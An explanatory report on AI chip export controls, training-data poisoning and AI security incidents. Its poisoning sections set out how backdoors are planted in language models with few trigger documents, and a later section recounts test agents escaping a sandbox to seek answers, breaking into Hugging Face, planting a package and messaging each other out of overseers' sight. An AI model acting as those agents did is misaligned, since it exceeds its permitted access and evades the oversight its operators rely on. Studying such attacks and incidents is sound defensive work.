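Damage to a data centre can also make its chips harder to track. In ordinary times, few chips leave a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 export-controlled Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 per cent a year needed replacing. At that rate, four or five chips would leave a hall of 1,000 each year. After a strike, all 1,000 might leave within weeks, handled by salvage crews and insurers who have never dealt with export controls. Some of the chips may still work.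 Attestation can't identify a chip without power, and nobody is likely to look for one that the owner has listed as destroyed. The owner could reduce the risk by recording each serial number before anything leaves the site and giving the list to the manufacturer, which could then spot a "destroyed" chip if it later came online.

### Licences for chips going to the UAE

The United States changed its licensing rules for the UAE twice after the strikes. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS gave the UAE more favourable treatment in July 2026, when it amended the country groups on which licensing depends. Among other things, approved entities in the UAE became eligible for more licence exceptions.

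The November 2026 rule kept that treatment. Most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve applications. No licence is needed if the recipient and all end users are on BIS's list of pre-approved entities.

Holland & Knight, by contrast, describe the UAE requirement as one of the rule's new restrictions. Both accounts can be right if the July change removed the UAE from a group whose members already needed licences, because BIS would then have had to name the country separately in November. That seems the most likely explanation.

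The attacks may not have led to the July change four months later. Legal 500 gives no reason for it, and there were commercial reasons for easier access before the war. Nvidia had already sought licences to ship advanced chips to the UAE, as Semafor noted the day after the strikes, and Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, was already planned. The war might also have been a reason to send fewer chips there.

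A licence is a weak barrier when approval is presumed, though BIS still learns from the application who is buying and how much. According to Legal 500, the exemption for approved entities does not override the new controls on data centres that serve Chinese customers, so an approved Emirati data centre may still need a licence if it rents too much capacity to them.

### How Chinese companies could rent what they couldn't buy

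In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. National Law Review explains that the rule did not specify whether a data centre in Malaysia that rented its chips to such a company had acquired them "for" that company. BIS had earlier advised that computing services fell outside its rules, which suggested that the data centre had not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank among the top importers of AI chips, far higher than expected for economies of their size.

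The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences for advanced chips worldwide, which would have covered much of this trade. Its allowance for small orders was 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips according to the White House. After BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, the replacement took 18 months.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the replacement, notes that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", so BIS did not end a working check. The rental gap existed before the decision not to enforce the rule, but that decision left it open longer and gave buyers time to use it.

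A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) states that Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips through rented capacity in Southeast Asia. In a letter reported by MeriTalk, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The letter is second-hand evidence of the training and does not establish that it was unlawful.

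BIS now says some of these rentals were illegal all along. It considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if the company buys them, even indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises anyone who broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed since 2023 without the industry noticing.

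If BIS is right, the gap was its three-year failure to enforce a rule against the largest Chinese tenants, but if its critics are right, there was no such rule. BIS's earlier advice makes the critics' view more persuasive, at least for operators who relied on it.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule's threshold of 12 million TPP applies to the access a data centre gives to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply.

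Because the threshold measures computing power, the number of chips it allows falls as chips improve. National Law Review worked out how many of each would exceed it:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

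The new threshold and the older "more than half" test catch different customers. A Chinese company that rents 4,000 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s has more than five times the new limit, but the older test misses it because it uses only 40 per cent of the site. The older test would catch a company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, which is under the new limit.

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and resources as a single system, even if only a digital connection joins them. A provider therefore can't avoid the licence by dividing one customer's chips among several of its own connected sites.

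Exporters must obtain customer checks from a data centre, and these must cover whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. This is broader than the suspended Affiliates Rule, which does not cover control without ownership. Holland & Knight add that a tenant from any other country can count if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A data centre is unlikely to find that in its usage logs, so it would have to ask the tenant and decide whether to believe the answer.

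One licence exemption is especially hard to verify. It covers computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", the kind of software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network, provided that somebody reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. A provider that can't see what a tenant is running can't easily tell whether chips rented for ranking products are also training a chatbot.

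The rule also doesn't reach chips installed in the United States, because nobody has exported them.

Data centres that already gave these companies significant computing power before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". At BIS's 2025 average of 62 days per application, an operator would have to apply by mid-December to expect an answer in time. Legal 500 notes that the rule does not specify what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no answer before the deadline.

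BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. BIS can add more countries, and says it may punish those that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia does this, its officials could compare the two figures and notice a site that imported far more chips than its electricity could run.

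The rule could delay backups during an emergency like the one in the Gulf. Suppose a Chinese-owned company rents 500 H100s from a provider, well under the limit. A drone damages the building, and the provider starts another 500 at a linked site while engineers try to save the first group. While the company has access to both groups, it has 1,000 H100s, so the provider needs a licence. Waiting two months for one would defeat the purpose of a backup. The strikes came more than eight months before the rule, so they don't show what a provider would do under it.

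### Early objections

China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised measures to protect Chinese interests, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. That response is predictable, since Chinese companies lose access. Non-American operators may share part of the complaint, because they have to investigate their customers for a US agency even if they bought their chips legally years ago.

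American lawyers have focused on whether BIS has the authority to impose the new control. WilmerHale point out that BIS seems to be regulating both exports and a service that non-US companies provide. BIS calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones, and argues that an operator who switches chips from a permitted use to a prohibited one has made a transfer that requires authorisation, even if the chips never move.

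BIS's legal authority seems stronger when it refuses to license new chips than when it tells a foreign operator what to do with chips the operator already has. It may not need to prove the latter authority in court, because an operator that wants next year's chips has a strong reason to comply anyway.

The 90-day provision is also vague. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift or define "significant" computing power for this purpose, although BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still clarify both points before the 90 days run out.

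The timing suggests that a scandal, not an outage or a war, prompted BIS to release the rule. It did so days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that his departure had heightened concern about rentals in Southeast Asia. The scandal probably affected the release date more than the contents, because 132 pages of regulation take longer than a few days to write.

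### Earlier plans to check cloud customers

The United States had considered more direct checks for years. An executive order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. A second order, in October 2023, told the department to propose that providers also report to the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule covering both requirements in January 2024. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the second order in January 2025, and it is unclear whether the department still intends to finish it.

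That proposal would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers wherever the chips were, including a customer renting chips in Virginia. The current November 2026 rule is triggered by the export of a chip, so it does not cover that customer.

BIS took a narrower approach in a policy statement. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Americans who help train an AI model may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company from an arms-embargoed country. The requirement depends on what the person knows, and a cloud provider that sees only which chips a customer uses and for how long may know very little about the work.

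The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over cloud access, is still before the Senate. Michael Lawler, the Republican who introduced it in the House, argued that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. His argument undercuts BIS's claim that part of the ban already existed. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

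### Auditing the capacity each customer gets

An auditor could check a provider's claims about its customers without seeing what they trained. Avellar and Grunewald propose an audit in which the provider uses the formula described earlier to calculate each customer's computation from its logs, then checks the total against the chip-hours it billed. The provider would report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year, and only on customers above some threshold.

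Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these audits as medium. Nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. Twice-yearly reports would also be slow, since a customer who started a three-month training run just after one report would finish about three months before the next.

If an attack destroyed the utilisation data, the auditor could still roughly estimate the total computation from billed hours and an assumed rate of use, or from power consumption. If the auditor assumed the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed but the tenant ran them at 50 per cent, the tenant would have done a quarter more work than estimated. Assuming the wrong number format could cause a larger error, of about a factor of two, because an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

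The November rule requires a simpler count, because its threshold applies to the computing power a customer can use at one time. The auditor only has to establish how many chips of each type the customer had access to, and billing records would often be enough. But a customer that keeps 700 H100s for three years never reaches the threshold, however much computation it does in total. An auditor who wanted to catch that would also need to know the total.

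Both counts become less useful if a customer splits its orders. Suppose providers have to report any customer who uses more than a million chip-hours in a quarter. A company that runs 2,000 chips for 90 days with one provider uses 4.32 million chip-hours, so the provider has to report it. If the company divides the work equally among five providers, each supplies 864,000 chip-hours and none has to report it. An audit of any one provider would find its records accurate.

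Splitting a large training run between distant buildings slows it down, because its chips exchange results constantly and connections between the buildings are much slower than those inside one. A collection of smaller jobs is easier to split. If the customer connected chips rented from two providers, the sites might count as linked under the November rule, but neither provider would necessarily know about the other.

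A lower reporting threshold would catch more of these customers, but also many more harmless ones. Sharing information between providers is more promising, but it works only if they can tell that five differently named customers have the same owner. The audit therefore depends on the earlier ownership check, which is the one a provider is most likely to rush in an emergency.

Wars make it harder to tell why a customer is splitting its work among several cloud providers. After the Gulf strikes, doing so became sensible for any large company, so a pattern that might have suggested evasion may now only mean that the customer is careful. Customers could help by declaring their backup capacity to each provider in advance, which would let auditors concentrate on undeclared arrangements.

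## How can training data be corrupted or go unchecked during a disruption?

An auditor who counts a cloud customer's chip-hours learns nothing about the data used in the training run. The developer has to check the data, which is harder than checking chips. Anyone can copy a dataset, and an altered copy looks much like a faithful one. Web pages can also change after a dataset lists them. The datasets are too large for anyone to read in full. One person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 1,500 years to read 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word), and developers train the largest models on trillions.

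### Two weaknesses in web datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider can get altered material into well-known datasets.

Attackers can corrupt training data by changing what a web address leads to after a dataset has listed it. Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because distributing the images would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user therefore downloads the images anew. If a website's domain name lapses, someone else can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. In 2023, gaining control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two large datasets would have cost about $60.

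The researchers bought some lapsed domains to find out whether people still downloaded these lists. They logged the requests and returned an error instead of an image. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with. They then replaced 1,000 of the about 400 million images in their own copy of one dataset and trained a model on it. The attack changed how the model classified a chosen image in 60 per cent of cases.

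The other weakness is the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. Wikipedia doesn't let developers crawl its live site for training data, so they use the copies it publishes twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but if the copying program reaches a page before they do, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently. Because the schedule was predictable, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent. They made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's blocks and rate limits to stop anyone from reaching those totals.

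Six of the image datasets now come with hashes of the images, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them. But three newer datasets came out without hashes after Carlini and colleagues had published their warning. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing problem, though Carlini and colleagues do not report a change to the schedule.

They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the domain trick. In one dataset, they found a single domain that fitted the pattern, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample from a larger dataset. These results are mildly reassuring, but they cover only two datasets up to 2022.

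### How much bad data is enough?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute or the AI developer Anthropic.

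The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the trigger. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish. The researchers also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

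The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
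| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack. Attacks therefore don't seem to get harder as datasets grow, at least over this range, and a bigger dataset gives the attacker more places to put the poisoned documents.

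Spot checks are unlikely to find so few documents. If the documents in the largest training set averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them. A team that read 100,000 at random would have about a 9 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 250, by the same formula as for inspectors and fake chips. At a minute per document, one person would need about ten months of full-time work to read that sample. An automatic filter would probably do better against this attack, because long strings of random tokens are easy to recognise, but it would do less well against fluent text.

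Souly and colleagues also got a partly trained model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. In another experiment they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so that a trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so a dishonest contractor might be able to poison it, but the researchers note that this has been studied less than tampering with the web.

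The result has limits. A model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and it is unknown whether 250 documents would be enough in a training run of 10 trillion tokens, where they would make up about four in every 100 million tokens. More complicated behaviour may need more examples. Most importantly, the team did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives later safety training. Earlier studies the team cites are inconclusive. One found that gibberish backdoors did survive, but it used models of up to 7 billion parameters, the larger of which were trained on too little data to be realistic. Another found that backdoors last better in larger models, but its researchers did not plant them early in training. A few hundred documents can therefore make a small model produce gibberish when triggered, but nobody has yet shown that they can make a finished assistant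 dangerous.

### What a war or an outage could add

No well-documented case links a poisoned model to a war, a pandemic or an outage, but there are reasons to expect that such events would make poisoning easier.

A crisis may give volunteer moderators more work than they can handle. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors on English Wikipedia undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day. Suppose Wikipedia waited a day before finalising each copy, so that one bad edit in ten got through. If a war tripled the number of bad edits and tired volunteers caught only 70 per cent of them in a day, nine times as many would get through. This probably overstates the problem for the most prominent articles, because a major event also draws in experienced editors, who can restrict who may edit a page. Minor articles and small language editions are more exposed.

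A crisis may also put more old web addresses up for sale. In the newest datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, less than 0.3 per cent of the data pointed to expired domains, compared with over 6 per cent in the oldest. A war or recession that closes newspapers and small firms could cause domains to expire faster, though nobody has measured whether it does.

Propagandists can try to corrupt training data by publishing their own web pages, without tampering with existing data. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a network of websites usually called Pravda began republishing pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The sites seem to attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that the operators write for crawlers and chatbots, though that is hard to prove. It is also hard to show that the articles have affected training, because many chatbots search the web while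 they answer and may have found a claim there. A tester could ask the same question with search turned off. If the chatbot still repeats the claim, training data is a more likely source.

Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust material only if it appears on many different sites. In breaking news, a false claim can pass that test by accident, since dozens of outlets may repeat a single mistaken agency report. The owner of a propaganda network can also get a false claim past the test deliberately by publishing it on a hundred sites. Removing duplicates helps with exact copies but much less with translations and rewrites.

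Honest mistakes cause a similar problem. A crawler may save an early report of an explosion that names the wrong culprit, and miss the correction two days later. A hash check will not detect the error, because the saved page has not changed.

### The breach at Mercor

The data contractor Mercor confirmed at the end of March 2026 that intruders had breached its systems. It supplies training data to customers including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

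The trouble began with LiteLLM, a free tool that many companies use to connect their software to different AI models. On 24 March, two altered versions appeared on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. The Record reported evidence suggesting that somebody had taken over an account used to publish LiteLLM there. According to Datadog Security Labs, the altered versions gathered passwords, cloud credentials and secret keys from the computers that installed them.

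Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* reports that the altered versions of LiteLLM were available for only about 40 minutes, but the software has millions of downloads a day. At 2 million a day, spread evenly, there would be about 56,000 in 40 minutes. Fewer people than that would have received the malicious code, because many systems are set to install a particular older version. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of organisations affected.

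According to TechInformed, the attack was part of a wider campaign that began five days earlier with Trivy, a tool companies use to scan their software for security flaws. Some victims may therefore have been running a security scan when the intruders got in.

It is less clear what the intruders took from Mercor. A gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data, including source code, a user database, video interviews and passports, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors cyberattacks. teiss, a security news site, notes that nobody had independently verified the claim, and Mercor declined to say whether anyone had accessed customer or contractor data. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) treats the exposure of training information as established, but an AI system wrote that summary, so it adds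 little evidence.

The breach is confirmed, but the theft of training data is an unverified claim. None of these accounts reports that anyone altered training data, though stolen credentials might have let someone change files as well as copy them.

If the passports and interviews are genuine, the theft could also weaken future checks. Data companies rely heavily on knowing who their workers are, and someone with a vetted specialist's passport and interview recording could more easily pose as that specialist. The company would then have to rely on sampling the work, which is a poor way to catch a few hundred bad examples among many thousands.

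The OECD entry also reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor. Pausing was a sensible precaution, but a developer that drops a supplier mid-project may need a replacement within days, with little time to vet the replacement's staff or test its work. No public evidence shows that Meta or any other customer bought data carelessly as a result.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download models and datasets, so tampering there could affect many training runs. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the closed test environment and searched for the test answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might hold.

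Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police, but did not yet know who was behind it. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part in the intrusion on 21 July. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

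The agents got in through a dataset. Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload, and the agents built files that made those servers reveal secrets and later run commands. From there, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, they ran code on 41 servers and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. The two companies' accounts together give this picture:

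| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Private customer datasets | Read material from five, all apparently related to the test |
| Other people's public models and datasets | No tampering found |
| Private source code | Copied four repositories and modified one; nobody merged or released the change |
| Published software packages | No tampering found |
| Public dataset pages under the agents' control | Stored commands and stolen data there |

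The figure of five comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs and matched them with its own records. This reconstruction is good evidence that the agents left other datasets alone, but it covers only the actions investigators could recover.

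The agents had some means of altering public data. They had found login credentials for 14 users, with permission to change files. OpenAI also describes an agent that "repurposed" a public dataset page to store private material, but does not identify the page's owner. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, sensibly separates what the models did from what the surrounding systems permitted, and those systems permitted a good deal more than the agents appear to have done.

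Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Publishers could find unexpected changes to their files by reviewing that activity. People who had only downloaded a dataset could instead download it again and compare its hash with the original's, if they had recorded that before July. A hash displayed on the site would be weaker evidence, because an intruder with enough access might change both the file and the displayed hash.

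Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. A company that could not run such a model would have taken longer to tell its users whether their data was safe.

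On 9 July, one of the agents placed its own software in OpenAI's internal package store under the name of a trusted package. Any job that requested the package by name could have received the agent's version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A job that requested the package by its hash would have rejected the substitute.

OpenAI had warnings before this. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the same kind of test but let it continue. After the package store failed on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken it over. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 9 July, agents had reached the internet through another flaw in the same store. A longer pause might not have revealed that flaw, which nobody had known about. But it might have given the leaders responsible for incident response time to learn that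 the agents were using the store to leave one another messages, which some staff had already seen.

### Which checks would a hurried team skip?

A team in a hurry is most likely to skip record-keeping and waiting periods, because both take time now and help only if something turns out to be wrong. Automatic checks are easier to keep running, at least until they start rejecting data.

Hashes can reveal whether training data has changed. The publisher records a hash of each item when it adds the item to the list, and the user's download program discards anything that no longer matches. This takes little effort, but it also rejects harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hash. The check would have discarded 62 per cent of the remaining images, probably almost all of them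 harmless. A team with a deadline might well switch it off. People neglect hashes in ordinary times too. For each of two older datasets with hashes, Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts and found only one that could check them.

The publisher protects the list of hashes by signing it with a secret key, and users verify the signature with the matching public key. If an intruder at the hosting site changes both the data and the hashes, the signature no longer matches. The secret key has to be kept where the intruder can't reach it. This is a real concern, because OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face's own signing material to forge an access token. Signing also fails if someone takes over the publisher's signing system. A public log of every release would help in that case, because the intruder could not quietly give one customer a different version from everyone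 else's. Checking a signature takes a moment, so a hurried team would probably skip it only if the supplier had never provided one and the team had no time to insist on one.

Provenance records take more work. For each item, somebody has to record the source, the date of collection, the hash, any later changes and, for contractors' work, who produced it. If a developer learns that intruders had access to a contractor's systems for one week, it can use dated records to set aside only that week's work. Otherwise it has to throw out everything from that contractor or keep data the intruders may have altered. Someone buying data urgently may accept the files and ask for the records later, when the contractor may no longer be able to reconstruct them.

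Holding back new material gives other people time to find problems. If Wikipedia waited a day instead of five minutes before finalising a page, the share of bad edits that editors undo in time would rise from about 50 to 90 per cent. A one-day wait before installing new software would also have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM. But the wait also delays genuine security fixes, so a team needs a way to review urgent ones and let them through early. Waiting usually matters little for training data, because training takes months anyway and a chatbot can look up today's news. It matters more if a team wants its model to know about recent events, such as a war that started last week.

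Testing comes after training, when the pressure to release is greatest. A hurried team would probably still run its standard tests and cut the slower search for hidden behaviour. But standard tests are poor at finding backdoors, because a poisoned model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, even phrases that resembled the trigger rarely activated the backdoor. If the team finds a backdoor, more training on clean data may weaken it without removing it. Going back to a version saved before the bad data went in would be safer, but the team can only pick the right version if it recorded when that happened.

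## What could go wrong with frontier AI when these checks lapse?

The best-documented danger is military use of restricted chips. Chinese military units have asked for Nvidia chips by name in hundreds of public tenders, and some appear to have received them. People also fear large training runs that no regulator knows of, models weakened by poisoned data or altered hardware, and theft of models or computing time while monitoring is down. There is no well-documented case in which a crisis interrupted a check and one of these harms followed, and the tenders don't show that a crisis helped the military buyers.

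### A training run that no regulator knows of

Smugglers have probably already moved enough chips to train a model far larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Under the formula for a tenant's computing use, about 6,700 chips could match that total if every chip were an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and all of them worked on one model for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

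| H100s | What the number represents | Operations in 90 days | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One server | 2.5 × 10^22 | about 1/840 |
| 750 | Roughly the November 2026 licensing threshold | 2.3 × 10^24 | about 1/9 |
| 50,000 | Megaspeed's unaccounted-for chips, if all were H100s | 1.6 × 10^26 | about 7 times |
| 290,000 | Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggled chips | 9 × 10^26 | about 43 times |

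The last two rows exceed California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the 290,000 chips are almost certainly not in one cluster. They arrived over several years, and dozens of dealers sold them to competing buyers. Many are presumably answering users' requests rather than training models. A single training run also needs fast connections between its chips and a lot of power. At the power-per-chip ratio in the Super Micro case, 290,000 chips would draw more than 360 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or an electricity company.

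Breakdowns are another obstacle for anyone training a large model on smuggled chips, because they can't easily send broken ones back to Nvidia. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, mostly because of hardware faults.

A smaller training run is more plausible. About 6,800 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in 90 days. In the Super Micro case, servers holding roughly 16,000 chips allegedly went to China within a few weeks in 2025. That figure assumes they cost about the same per chip as the other servers in the case. Passing California's threshold in 90 days would take about twice as many chips as those servers held, or 11 per cent of the low estimate.

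The closest thing to evidence of such a run is second-hand. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, relied on smuggled Nvidia chips to continue training its models. If the report is right, smuggled chips have already contributed to a prominent model, but the report doesn't establish how many DeepSeek used or how large the run was.

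Smuggling gives a Chinese developer more computing power but not necessarily more secrecy, because a company in China can already train a model on lawfully bought chips without telling any US regulator. A lapsed check is more likely to hide a training run in a rented data centre in a country such as Malaysia, where the provider would normally know who the tenant was and how many chips it had used.

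Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, outscored the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. By a rough calculation, 750 H100s could supply those hours in about five months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so the whole project took more chip-hours.

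Epoch AI has estimated that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the ninefold gap in computation between 750 chips and GPT-4 would close in a little over two years. A developer can reduce the computation further through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The new model's operation count then leaves out most of the computation used to develop the old one.

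A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable models each year. Training a model that can help someone attack a power grid, for example, will eventually take fewer than 10^26 operations. The threshold stays useful for longer if the concern is a rival taking the lead, because the leading developers apply the same methods to far more chips.

### What Chinese military buyers asked for

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, studied more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that more than 540 of them list a specific AI chip model. (The PLA, or People's Liberation Army, is China's armed forces.) The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 (the A100's China version) in 70, the H100 (the A100's successor) in 58 and the H800 in 17.

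These totals include some requests for chips that were legal at the time. The United States did not restrict the A100 until October 2022, and the A800 was legal for about a year. The 58 H100 records are better evidence of demand for restricted chips, because the restrictions began around the time Nvidia started shipping the H100.

A tender also shows only what a buyer wanted. The Wire China describes the 540 records as models that military units and academies "sought". Thubron notes in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that the records don't prove every purchase succeeded. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, still said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military.

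The contract awards are better evidence for his claim than the requests are. In the largest award WireScreen documented, the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, ordered a cluster of 474 servers from a Chinese distributor for about $55 million. In another, a military logistics force bought about $2.8 million of computing time from a commercial provider inside China, so it received no chips that a border officer could have stopped.

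WireScreen also found failed tenders and suppliers who ran short. Costello said the controls "raised the cost of acquisition at every stage". The records are therefore evidence that the controls delayed or deterred some purchases and that others got through.

Nvidia argues that the quantities are too small to matter. Its spokesman said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. Many of the records are for a single server with eight chips, according to Thubron. But not every order was that small. The 474-server cluster would have about 3,800 chips if each server held eight.

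Nvidia's argument is also stronger for training a frontier model than for using one. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a military laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025. The laboratory wanted to use them with existing Chinese models, including a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, to study how objects appear to radar-like and infrared sensing. At two bytes per parameter, that model takes up 140 gigabytes, which just fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Sixteen could therefore run several copies or adapt the model to the laboratory's own data.

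The Chinese military can benefit from US-designed chips without buying any. DeepSeek trained its models on such chips. McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found military requests for systems built on those models, including one to command groups of unmanned vehicles and one for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions. They conclude that slowing China's civilian developers would also slow its military.

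That seems right, but it weakens the link between military harm and lapsed checks. DeepSeek bought at least some of its chips when they were legal to buy, and anyone can download many of its models. Even a perfect inspection of every military laboratory would not stop soldiers from using those models.

McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess the scale of the military's use of US chips because they rely on the military's published tenders. Many of those tenders also ask for domestic technology. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), an earlier study with the same limitation, examined thousands of tenders from 2023 and 2024 for uses such as command, surveillance and targeting. Tenders are good evidence of what the armed forces want, but much weaker evidence of whether the technology works.

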